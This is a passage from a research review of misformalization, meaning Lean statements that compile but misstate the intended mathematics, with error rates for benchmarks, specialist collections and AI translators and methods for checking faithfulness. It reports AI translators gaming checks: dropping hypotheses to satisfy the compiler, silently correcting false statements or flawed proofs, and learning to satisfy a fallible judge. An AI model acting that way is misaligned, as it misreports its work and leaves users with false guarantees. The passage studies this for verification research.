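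The two figures may also count different things. Fixes arrive as pull requests, and a statement may need several. Contributors needed four to get one question about subgraphs right. A single pull request can also correct several statements, since Google DeepMind lets variants of a problem share a file. Dividing 511 by 3,604 gives 14%, which matches the frozen sample only by coincidence. The 511 includes all repairs made over the life of the project, even repairs of earlier repairs, while the sample's figure covers statements that were wrong in one version.

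In AnnalsChallenge, the AI audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations (22%). The specialists who wrote these 11 had already reviewed and approved them. For another 7 papers, the formalization matched the text, but the published theorem was false because it omitted a necessary assumption. The audit found no mathematically significant problems in the other 32.

The published slips are nearly all trivial. A theorem by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a certain set to be nonempty, which the paper leaves implicit. A theorem by Larry Guth and James Maynard contains an inequality that may fail when a parameter T equals 1, so the Lean version requires T > 1. Manjul Bhargava's theorem on random polynomials is false for degree 2, so the Lean version starts at degree 3. Human reviewers had caught similar slips in two other papers, including a definition that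 used the "least" real number instead of the greatest. None of these would mislead a specialist, but a proof assistant would have rejected any attempted proof of the theorems as printed.

The error rate is a little over 2% for benchmarks that language models largely wrote, at least 14% for a collection that experienced contributors had reviewed, and 22% for theorems that specialists formalized over ten months. The rate most likely rises because each search was more thorough than the one before. The Annals theorems are also longer and rely on more definitions, which creates more opportunities for error, so the figures don't show that specialists make more mistakes than language models. Review by competent people still leaves a substantial number of errors, and a low count may reflect a weak search.

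### Effects on benchmark scores

Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. To measure the downward effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 statements with certified faults from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. The flawed versions were unprovable, so both provers they tested solved none. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The models and the sample were small, but the test shows that some of the failures were due to the faulty statements rather than the provers' ability.

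Errors in ProofNet's statements raised provers' pass rates. Other researchers had released a hand-corrected version, ProofNet#, and many of its corrections strengthened statements that were weaker than the original exercises. The provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested had lower pass rates on the corrected versions, but the paper does not give the size of the drop.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose a benchmark of 100 problems contains 5 false statements and 5 trivially easy ones, and a prover can solve half of the faithful problems. It solves 45 of the 90 faithful problems, none of the false ones and all 5 easy ones, for a score of 50. Its expected score on a fully corrected benchmark is also 50. The score is accurate even though a tenth of the statements are wrong and the prover may be unable to solve the correct versions of the 5 easy ones.

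### Errors that allow a false guarantee

For somebody who wants to rely on a proof, an error's effect matters more than its cause. An error that makes a statement false wastes time but doesn't create false confidence, because the statement can't be proved. The seven missing assumptions in the Annals papers are errors of this kind, as are the errors in `least_n` and `compare_sets`. The dangerous errors let a prover prove the statement while the intended claim remains unproved, as in `order_312` and `cyclic`.

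Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the frozen sample from *Formal Conjectures*, 4 were unprovable, 3 were weaker than intended and 7 had only minor shifts in meaning. On these figures, 3% of the statements would have allowed a false guarantee, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%. The minor shifts are hard to classify because even a small change can matter to people who depend on that detail. The certified faults in the benchmarks look worse, with about 120 presumably vacuous statements and 79 false ones, but that ratio depends on which faults the two checkers are good at finding.

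When an open question is misformalized, either a proof or a disproof can look like a solution. *Formal Conjectures* usually states such questions as "Is P true?" so that a system may prove or disprove P. The fault in the Lean version of Green's question about sums made it false, and a disproof from the case N = 1 would have looked like a solution. A faulty safety specification is more like an ordinary theorem, because people rely on it only after someone proves that a system satisfies it. If no system can satisfy it, developers will find out when every proof attempt fails.

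The same faulty definition can be harmless in one theorem and dangerous in another. No polynomial satisfies the definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients discussed earlier, so a theorem that one exists would be false, and the error would probably come to light. A theorem that every such polynomial has some property would be vacuously true and easy to prove. In a safety specification, a definition of "unauthorised access" that nothing satisfies would make the rule "no unauthorised access occurs" true of every system. Reviewers therefore need to know where a definition will be used before they can classify a mistake in it as harmless.

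Browning and colleagues do not say how many of their 11 mistakes made a theorem weaker and how many made it false. The 50 statements, with those mistakes corrected, have been on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for formal proofs, since August 17, 2026. By October 2, participants had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of them, and nobody had reported another misformalization. If the checker is sound, those 40 statements are true, but some could still be weaker than the published theorems.

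### What each search would miss

| | Who wrote the statements | How people found errors | Errors likely to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks | Mostly language models | Automatic checkers | A true, satisfiable statement that differs from the English problem |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Contributors, who review one another's work | Readers' corrections and AI proofs or disproofs | A weakened statement that is still too hard to prove |
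| AnnalsChallenge | Specialists, with a second review by hand | Repeated AI audits | A misreading that people and AI auditors share |

The automatic checkers don't use the English problem, so they can't compare it with the Lean version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues separately tested language models on that task. The checkers' advantage is that their certificates can't be disputed, whereas a correction in *Formal Conjectures* depends on somebody noticing a problem.

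The Annals team had the papers, specialist knowledge and the authors' email addresses, but still found some meanings hard to establish. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much authors in some fields leave to convention. An author may refer to a "solution" of a differential equation without saying whether it must be smooth or may satisfy the equation only in a weaker, averaged sense. The "Fourier transform" may be an explicit function or a more abstract object. Authors also omit the requirement that a set be measurable, meaning roughly that it has a well-defined size. An auditor who has only the text may choose the same wrong meaning as the person who formalized it.

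The definitions that a formal statement uses can also contain errors. On LeanEval, the Lean statement for *Finite-time singularity formation for C^{1,α} solutions to the incompressible Euler equations* takes only a few lines. One of its conditions is `IsLocalEulerEquationSolution`, which the Annals team defined for this theorem. A reader who checks only the displayed lines has to trust that the definition matches its name. Most of the collection's other definitions come from Mathlib, where more people have reviewed and used them.

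The 50 theorems are also among the easiest in the journal to state formally. Before choosing them, the team read all 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026, apart from corrections and retractions, and rated how hard each main theorem would be to formalize. At level 1, Mathlib already contains every definition the statement needs. At level 5, writing the definitions would be a major research project.

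| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers whose main theorem the team formalized |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 36 of 40 |
| Level 2 | 11 of 37 |
| Level 3 | 3 of 56 |
| Level 4 | None of 44 |
| Level 5 | None of 30 |

The ratings concern only the statements, so some theorems about finite groups are at the easy end even though their proofs depend on a classification that runs to more than ten thousand pages. Nearly two thirds of the papers (130) are at level 3 or above, and only 3 of these are in the collection. The team formalized theorems from 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics but from none of the 16 on Lie groups and related topics. Browning and colleagues find that in symplectic geometry and several other fields, it is often practically impossible even to state a theorem in Lean today.

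The 22% error rate therefore comes mainly from theorems whose concepts Mathlib already covered. A level 5 theorem would need many new definitions, each of which could contain a mistake and would have had few earlier users to notice it. Nobody has yet measured how often specialists get such statements wrong.

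## How often AI translators state the wrong theorem

The simplest AI translator is a language model that reads a sentence and writes a Lean statement in one attempt. Nothing checks the result, so the model may use a library name that does not exist, and the statement then fails to compile. (A statement compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed, with `sorry` in place of the proof.) An agent is a language model that can also call other programs and try again. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, built one around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and gave it three aids:

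- Drafting: Herald, a smaller model trained for translation, proposes a first version.
- Search: the agent looks up names in Mathlib with their types and definitions, or searches the web.
- Compiler feedback: the agent submits its file to Lean and reads the error messages.

In one run, the agent had to translate a claim about nonconstant polynomials. It tried the names `Polynomial.IsConstant` and `Polynomial.isConstant`, then settled on the condition that the degree is not 0. A run ends when Lean first accepts the file, or after 24 steps. The agent's instructions include checking the meaning before it finishes, but the software doesn't enforce this.

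### Eight systems on 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. On a random sample, the test's results matched the majority verdict of human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

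The gap in the table is the percentage of statements that compiled minus the percentage accepted. The last two columns count only rejected translations that a later review found to be wrong.

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Gap, in points | Real errors, in points | Real errors as a share of what compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 58% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 68% |
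| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 60% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 47% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 13% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 27% |

A small gap can be misleading. Kimina-Prover's gap is only 6.5 points because so little of its output compiled, but most of what did compile was wrong. The last column is more useful for judging whether to trust a statement that compiles.

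Three people read all 67 of the agent's rejected translations and, by majority vote, judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. For the other systems, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each rejection with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the review. Many of the errors they found were obvious, such as tautologies, contradictory hypotheses, or `True` in place of a condition.

One of the agent's errors concerns a theorem about logarithms. An analytic function g on a region Z of the complex plane has a logarithm exactly when two conditions hold: g is never 0, and g takes every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent wrote the condition on loops essentially like this:

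```
∀ x : Z, ∀ γ : Path x x, ∃ γ₀ : Path (g x) (g x),
  Path.Homotopic γ₀ (Path.refl _)
```

This condition requires that, for every loop γ in Z, there is some loop γ₀ that can shrink to a point. But γ₀ doesn't have to be related to γ, so a loop that never leaves its starting point always satisfies the condition. The Lean theorem therefore states that every analytic function that is never 0 has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the complex plane without 0.

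Another exercise states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the agent's hypotheses without containing the identity. One of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

Both of these theorems are false and so can't be proved, unlike the tautologies and the statements with contradictory hypotheses.

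### How much of the gain from compiler feedback is real

Zhang and colleagues tested what each aid contributes by running the agent on all 227 statements with every combination of the three. Feedback had by far the largest effect, raising the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 points and the share accepted by 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain in compilation, were statements that compiled but failed the test of meaning. Some of those rejections must be the judges' mistakes, since about one in five of their rejections of the full agent's statements was wrong.

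According to Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) in *Sage*, an agent that sees only compiler messages often removes an error by dropping or trivialising the hypothesis that caused it. But the counts suggest that feedback seldom spoils a translation that was already good. With no aids, 54 statements compiled and the judges accepted 45. With feedback alone, 203 compiled and they accepted 127. Feedback made 90 statements acceptable and only 8 unacceptable. It mostly changed statements that had failed to compile, making some right and others wrong. The wrong ones leave a user worse off, because there is no longer a compiler error to alert them.

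A long repair process suggests that a translation may be wrong. In the settings with feedback, the judges accepted 83% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24, though harder statements presumably take more steps anyway.

With feedback alone, 76 of the agent's translations compiled but were rejected, and 127 were accepted. Adding search cut the first number to 57 and raised the second only to 132. A translation that compiled was therefore more likely to be acceptable. Drafting had no measurable effect on acceptance. At least one of the eight settings produced an acceptable translation for 175 of the 227 statements, so running several would help if somebody could tell which result is right.

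### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With a single attempt and no tools, they produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, more than the agent had. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations, but had accepted only 21% of its own one-attempt translations.

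That left 54 rejections. The AI review classified 4 of them as translation errors, one by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5. It attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to defective exercises and 7 to both. Some of the evidence that GPT-5.2 graded inconsistently doesn't depend on the AI review. In nine cases GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, but Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these cases the translations were identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

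A judge that is right most of the time will produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose it rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of a system's translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if 1% are wrong, only 8% of its rejections are correct.

Errors were found in 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's, compared with at least 27% for the GPT-5.2 agent. The 0.5% and 1.4% figures are minimums because nobody reviewed the 378 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If GPT-5.2 misses about one error in ten, as it seems to have done with the agent, few errors remain among them. But a stronger model's errors may be subtler, and an older judge may miss more of them. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, so it assessed its own work. On translations that people had labelled,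 the review missed about one error in six. The exercises come from public textbooks that both models may have seen in training.

In three exercises that are false as printed, Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing hypothesis, while GPT-6 Astra translated the text literally. The review counted neither approach as an error. But if the text is someone's own requirement, fixing it without telling them hides the fact that the requirement was faulty.

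AI translators can silently correct proofs in the same way. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model returned a correct proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance of that proof was therefore not evidence that the original argument was valid.

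### Aristotle on problems from Pólya and Szegő

Igor Rivin tested Harmonic's Aristotle, which wrote both the statements and the proofs, on 823 problems from a classic analysis book by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. According to *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), Aristotle produced a complete proof for 97.6% of the problems but stated only 67.3% of them correctly. It therefore proved a wrong or incomplete statement for at least 30% of the problems.

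One problem states that the weights 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units, using both pans, in exactly one way. Aristotle proved the weaker statement that there is at least one way. In another of Rivin's examples, the code broke off before the main theorem, so some of the failures are unfinished work rather than mistranslations.

The 67.3% figure is less reliable than it looks because Rivin doesn't explain who or what judged correctness. Three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026) had compared seven language models on 317 problems from the same book. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the seven, judged the answers, and scanning errors had corrupted a fifth of the problems. Missing answers counted as failures, which lowered GPT-5.4's score to 38%, although 85 of the 100 statements it returned for uncorrupted problems were correct. Rivin also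 promotes a competing pipeline, which he scores at 97.4%.

In a smaller test of Aristotle, the human reviewers in "Beyond Compilation" judged 47 of 59 statements faithful. Six of the other 12 failed to compile, so about 11% of the statements that compiled were wrong. This result is hard to compare with Rivin's, because he also wanted proofs and his book is probably harder to formalize than textbook exercises.

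*From 2.8% to 100%* (2026), posted on Rivin's site in January, was more positive. It reported that Aristotle had verified all 80 of the Pólya–Szegő formalizations submitted to it, and praised Aristotle for correcting formalization errors automatically. Correcting a statement changes it, so the proof success rate can't show whether the corrections were right.

### Research-level statements

Textbook exercises mostly use standard concepts, whereas research papers often define their own. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes one main result from each of 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the Lean code, and five specialists corrected it. They substantively changed 31% of the theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. Some of these changes may not have concerned meaning, but the statements were clearly weaker than the proofs.

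Wang and colleagues also asked models to translate the theorems without help and to choose their own definitions. A translation counted as correct only if an automatic search could prove it equivalent to the specialists' version. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 11.2%. This figure is a minimum, because proving that two sets of definitions agree can be hard, and the test therefore rejects many good translations. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar test on pairs of accepted translations, each pair from the same textbook exercise, and it confirmed only 62% of the pairs. The 11.2% result predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and no study has given those two models a comparable test on research papers.

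Even a perfect translator would need more information than a research paper contains. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that asks a paper's authors what they meant. For one statistics paper with seven results, the system had to make 94 interpretations explicit, and only the authors could settle four further points, such as whether a constant may depend on the sample size. Five of the seven results did not hold as printed.

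Supporting lemmas can also differ from the paper's even when the main theorem is correct. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. Bastounis and colleagues found that the corresponding Lean lemma needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. They accept that Lean has established the main theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse the paper's lemma can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

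### Rewarding faithful translation

The easiest way to improve a translator is to tell it what to avoid. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), the agent's instructions describe statements that compile but are wrong or vacuous as the "#1 failure mode", and direct the agent to leave a hard proof unfinished rather than weaken the claim.

Hirtz and colleagues add feedback about meaning to the repair loop. After each draft, a language model compares the Lean statement with the original, lists anything missing, wrong or added, and proposes a correction. The translator receives this along with the compiler's messages, and the loop stops early only if the draft passes both checks. With up to four attempts per problem, the system produced a statement that compiled and passed an AI judge for 73.3% of a set of competition problems, compared with 42.0% for a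 model trained specially for translation. On 175 olympiad problems that nobody had formalized before, the figures were 87.4% and 19.4%.

The same paper addresses an error specific to questions. "Find the smallest n such that…" isn't a statement, so a translator may guess the answer and write it into the theorem. This happened in 70.9% of cases with a simpler setup and in 2.7% with the paper's own.

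Other researchers check for faithfulness when training the translator or choosing among its translations. *ReForm* (2025) trains the translator by reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on an AI judge's verdict on whether the statement matches the problem. *CriticLean* (2025) also guides training with a critic model, using a checklist that includes unstated conditions such as nonzero divisors. Mohammad and Sheikh leave the translator unchanged, sample several translations and choose among them by testing their consequences, which reduced the rate of unfaithful statements by 47%.

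The judge's accuracy limits all of these methods, because a translator trained against a judge will learn to satisfy it even where it is wrong. GPT-5.2 would be poorly suited to training the newest models, since about nine in ten of its rejections of their translations did not reflect translation errors. Training on its verdicts would mostly discourage correct but unusual ways of writing a statement.

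### Low error rates and unread statements

AI translation has quickly become much more faithful. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a 2025 project in which 60.7% of the Lean statements that compiled failed a check of their meaning. About 30% of the GPT-5.2 agent's compiling statements were wrong, and the error rate found for the newest models is around 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the problems and judges differed, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

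Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many statements people rely on without reading them. Suppose that a specification for a kitchen robot has 300 rules and that errors in them are independent:

| Share of translations that are wrong | Wrong rules among 300, on average | Chance that all 300 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | Practically none |
| 1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |

The calculation applies to statements that people rely on directly, and to the definitions in them. It doesn't apply to the lemmas inside a proof, because if an AI system misstates a lemma and still completes the proof, the main theorem holds anyway, as with the Navier–Stokes lemma.

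Proof search can also make the error rate higher among proved statements than among all translations. In the earlier example of 1,000 difficult claims, the prover succeeded on 3% of the faithful statements and 90% of the weakened ones. If 10 of the 1,000 statements are weakened instead of 100, it proves about 30 faithful statements and 9 weakened ones. Nearly a quarter of its proofs are then of the wrong theorem, although the translator was right 99% of the time.

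## Methods for checking what a formal statement means

Even if a translator is wrong only 1% of the time, somebody has to find the wrong statements. Mathematicians have several methods for this, which catch different errors. The version of Erdős problem 7 that mistakenly allowed the modulus 1 illustrates them well. A file written for Formal Conjectures defined a covering system essentially like this:

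```
def IsCoveringSystem (A : Finset (ℤ × ℕ)) : Prop :=
  (∀ n : ℤ, ∃ p ∈ A, n ≡ p.1 [ZMOD p.2]) ∧
  ∀ p ∈ A, 0 < p.2
```

A is a finite set of pairs. The pair (5, 6) stands for the congruence "n is 5 mod 6", and `p.2` is the second number in a pair, the modulus. The theorem is about whether the moduli can all be different and odd. The set containing only (0, 1) is a trivial example, because every integer is 0 mod 1. *Solution of the Minimum Modulus Problem for Covering Systems* (Hough, 2013) excludes that set by requiring 1 < m₁ < m₂ < … < mₖ, and changing `0 < p.2` to `1 < p.2` excludes it from the formal statement.

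### Review by the person who posed the problem

The person who posed a problem knows what it was meant to ask. For the Erdős problems, Adamczewski and Bloom relied on Bloom as the next best reader, since Bloom has collected the problems and their histories. Bloom read the AI translations and, where a problem was not well posed, chose the candidate question closest to its spirit.

The benchmark accepts only a proof or disproof of a statement, so Adamczewski and Bloom had to change some questions. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

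Adamczewski and Bloom describe problem 7 as asking for moduli that are "odd and greater than 1", which rules out the trivial solution. But this one-line description omits the requirement that the moduli be different, so the congruences 0, 1 and 2 mod 3 satisfy it as written. The omission does no harm, because they treat the Lean statement as authoritative, but it shows that specialists can leave conventions unstated even when they are trying to be explicit.

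No study has measured how often a problem's author misses an error in its formal version, but some figures exist for other qualified readers. Zhang and colleagues asked people with graduate training in mathematics or computer science to read the translations that AI judges had rejected. One reviewer accepted 22 of 67, and another accepted 8 of 62. Checks in Lean later showed that, across the study, the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful statements. One of them omitted the hypothesis a ≤ b, without which the theorem is false. A condition like `0 < p.2` is just as easy to overlook.

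### Small test theorems

A programmer tests a function by running it on inputs with known outputs. One can test a definition similarly, by proving small theorems that should hold if it is right. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about definitions. Together these make up 36% of the collection, and about 98% of them are proved there.

The tests are unevenly spread. Nearly half of the collection's 2,994 supporting statements, a count that includes some textbook results, accompany integer sequences from an online encyclopedia. The 2,770 research-level statements about Erdős problems have only 654 supporting statements.

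Trying to prove a known fact using a definition can reveal an error in it, as one of the repaired definitions shows. A group has polynomial growth if there are constants C and d such that, for every n ≥ 1, products of at most n generators give at most C·nᵈ elements. An early Lean version also required this for n = 0. The product of no generators is the identity, so the count at n = 0 is 1, while C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. If d = 0, the count never exceeds C, so the group must be finite. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group. An attempt to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have failed and led to the error.

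For covering systems, one might write these two tests (leaving out the proofs):

```
example : IsCoveringSystem {(0,2), (0,3), (1,4), (5,6), (7,12)}
example : ¬ IsCoveringSystem {(0,1)}
```

The first is true under both the faulty and the repaired definition, so it doesn't reveal the fault. The second is false under the faulty definition, but anyone who thinks of writing it has already noticed the problem.

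Known theorems can expose errors that nobody foresaw, but some theorems miss a given error. Hough proved that the smallest modulus of a covering system with distinct moduli is at most 10¹⁶. This remains true if the modulus 1 is allowed, so it doesn't expose the faulty definition. The comments in the Formal Conjectures file also mention a 2022 theorem by Balister and colleagues, which states that the distinct moduli of a covering system cannot all be odd and squarefree (divisible by no square greater than 1). Under the faulty definition, (0, 1) is a counterexample to this theorem because 1 is odd and squarefree.

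### Quick attempts at proof and disproof

Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the statements and their negations. When people inspect what it has proved or disproved, they mostly find misformalizations. AlphaProof's smaller setting takes only about three minutes per attempt on one of Google's AI chips, and it proves 43% of the frozen sample of 100 statements.

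Any prover that tries the set {(0, 1)} can settle the faulty version of problem 7. The version with moduli greater than 1 is much harder. GPT-6 Astra failed to settle it in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, at a cost of more than $500. Failure after that much effort is some evidence that no similar loophole remains, but a statement slightly weaker than intended can still be very hard.

Failed searches are weaker evidence when the prover is weaker. In ten runs at each of two settings, AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in the frozen sample, but a later audit found that four of them were unprovable as written.

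The automatic checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues would probably miss the error in problem 7. Some look for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, but this theorem is true and has no hypotheses. Another looks for variables that a statement introduces but never uses. It should flag the GPT-5.2 agent's faulty theorem about logarithms, where the condition never used the loop γ.

Users of the proof assistant Isabelle have had similar tools for over a decade. Quickcheck tests a statement on random values, and Nitpick searches for a small finite structure in which the statement fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Lean's richer type system makes such tools harder to build.

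### Translation back into English

In back-translation, a language model is given only the Lean statement and describes it in English, and a person or another model compares this description with the original informal statement. This lets people who can't read Lean help with the checking. In a test by Mohammad and Sheikh, the method detected 59% of the errors they had introduced and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements.

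A literal back-translation of the faulty Lean statement of problem 7 would be "Is there a finite set of congruences, with distinct, odd, positive moduli, such that every integer satisfies at least one of them?" This describes the code accurately and also seems to match the original question, which never mentions the modulus 1. The file already contained an English comment stating that every modulus is positive. Back-translation would help here only if the reader noticed that "positive" allows a modulus of 1.

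Misleading names are another problem. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. An early Lean version applied Mathlib's `Partition` to subgroups. For subgroups, `Partition` requires only that the parts generate the whole group, which they can do without together containing all its elements. Most readers would translate it as "partition", and a translator or judge has to look up the definition to notice the difference.

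### Independent translations and proofs of equivalence

Two translators who work separately may make different mistakes. If Lean can prove their statements equivalent, either both are faithful or both are wrong in the same way. BEq, a method that Zhang and colleagues adapted, searches for proofs that each statement implies the other. It also checks that each proof uses the statement it assumes, because otherwise any two true theorems would count as equivalent.

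Zhang and colleagues took 40 translations that an expert had confirmed and compared them with other accepted translations of the same exercises. BEq certified 113 of 183 pairs as equivalent, including all 46 in which the two statements differed only superficially. Of the 137 pairs that differed more, it certified 67, or 49%.

The other 70 pairs are unresolved, because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ. Most of the certificates (105) came from a tactic that searches Mathlib for a result to finish the proof, and an older language model added only 8. A stronger prover would probably certify more pairs. The translations were not independent, because GPT-5.2 produced all of them, though with different sets of tools.

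Suppose one translator of problem 7 writes `0 < p.2` and another writes `1 < p.2`. The second statement implies the first. To prove the converse, BEq would have to prove that a covering system with distinct odd moduli greater than 1 exists, which is the open problem. BEq would therefore return no verdict, but this wouldn't raise suspicion because it also returns no verdict for many faithful pairs. If both translators wrote `0 < p.2`, BEq would immediately certify the two statements as equivalent.

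Comparing the definitions works better. It is easy to show that the two versions of `IsCoveringSystem` accept different sets, because {(0, 1)} satisfies only one of them. A person then only has to decide whether {(0, 1)} should count as a covering system.

### AI judges

Zhang and colleagues used a test in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both had to accept a translation. On a random sample of Aristotle's output, the test matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases. It rejected three statements that people considered faithful and accepted two that they did not.

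Five disagreements are too few to show whether the judges are too strict or too lenient, but other data suggest that they are too strict. People confirmed about 96% of the judges' acceptances in two separate samples. They confirmed only about four in five rejections of the GPT-5.2 agent's compiling translations and 4 of 7 rejections of Aristotle's.

Asking the same judge again does not help much. GPT-5.2 had rejected 50 translations by newer models that a later review did not count as translation errors. When Zhang and colleagues had it grade each one five more times, it still rejected 37 of them in a majority of the grades. It also accepted two of the four real errors it had previously rejected. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference.

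Ammanamanchi and colleagues used AI models to look for specific faults instead. They asked the models whether each of 92 problems, drawn from known corrections to benchmarks, contained any of six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its reports were correct. On a combined measure of both rates, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54 for wrong definitions, 0.15 for translation errors and 0.10 for faults in the source problem. The two models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and newer models have overtaken both. The models used to audit AnnalsChallenge in 2026 found mistakes that specialists had missed.

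In March 2026, a contributor asked Claude to review the file for problem 7, and Claude found the error. In its report, Claude first described the problem as precise, with "no meaningful ambiguity", then mentioned the modulus 1 as a minor subtlety. After working through the definition, it concluded that {(0, 1)} makes the theorem trivially true. It also noticed that the file for another problem in the collection required moduli of at least 2.

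The rest of the review was less reliable. Before it got to the problem with modulus 1, Claude had recommended adding the theorem about squarefree moduli and proposed a Lean statement that used the faulty definition. That statement is false for the reason Claude gave two sections later, but Claude never went back to correct it. Claude also approved a reference that listed a paper by Hough and Nielsen under the title of Hough's solo paper. These errors hardly affect the main finding, because anyone can check that every integer is 0 mod 1.

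A human reviewer suggested that the instructions ask whether the formalization was faithful to the source instead of whether it was "correct", because an AI model might take "correct" to mean that the Lean code compiles. The reviewer also asked for test statements.

### Checking many consequences at once

Mohammad and Sheikh's method generates tests automatically. For an English statement and a candidate Lean translation F, it works as follows:

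1. A program alters the English statement in a known way, for example by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis.
2. A language model writes claims, called probes, that follow from the original but not from the altered version, or the other way round.
3. Another model translates the probes into Lean, and the program discards any that don't compile.
4. For each probe, Lean has up to 30 seconds to derive it from F.
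5. The program computes a score between 0 and 1 from the share of probes that behave as expected, giving some kinds of error more weight. A score of at least 0.93 means acceptance and a score below 0.78 means rejection. Anything in between goes to a person.

On the paper's benchmark, the method did much better than back-translation or an AI judge. The table gives the share of errors each method detected at a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

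| Method | Quantifier errors | Hypothesis errors | Type errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 66% | 61% | 40% | 59% |
| AI judge | 74% | 67% | 42% | 63% |
| Probes | 94% | 93% | 66% | 90% |

The benchmark favours the probes because Mohammad and Sheikh built it from the kinds of error the probes target. They also tested the methods on 384 translations that an AI system had produced and two experts had labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.77 for the probes and 0.58 for the AI judge. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81.

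Mohammad and Sheikh call the result a certificate and support it with a theorem. If each probe has probability α of exposing an error, then k independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵏ, which is below a chosen δ once k is at least (1/α) ln(1/δ). They estimate that α is about 0.31 for type errors, so eight probes should miss only about 5% of them (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). In practice the method had 32 probes in total for all kinds of error, and it missed 34% of the type errors. A likely reason is that the errors vary widely in how easily probes expose them, so the average α overstates the chance of exposing the hard ones.

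The certificate also assumes that the language model is right about which probes should follow, that Lean finds the proofs that exist, and that the English has a single clear meaning. Lean's search misses about 7% of the implications it could in principle prove, and these misses caused 63% of the false alarms on the AI system's translations. The probes may also leave out the case that matters, as they did with the theorem about monoids. A score over a set of tests can help people decide what to read first, but it doesn't prove that a formal statement is faithful.

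The outcome on problem 7 depends on a single probe, "Every covering system with distinct moduli contains at least two congruences", which is true under the usual definition. If the translated probe uses the faulty definition, {(0, 1)} refutes it and exposes the error. If the translator writes a new, correct definition instead, the probe is true and F passes. Most other probes would be useless because nobody knows the answer to problem 7, so Lean could neither derive them from F nor refute them.

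### Shared blind spots and dishonest translators

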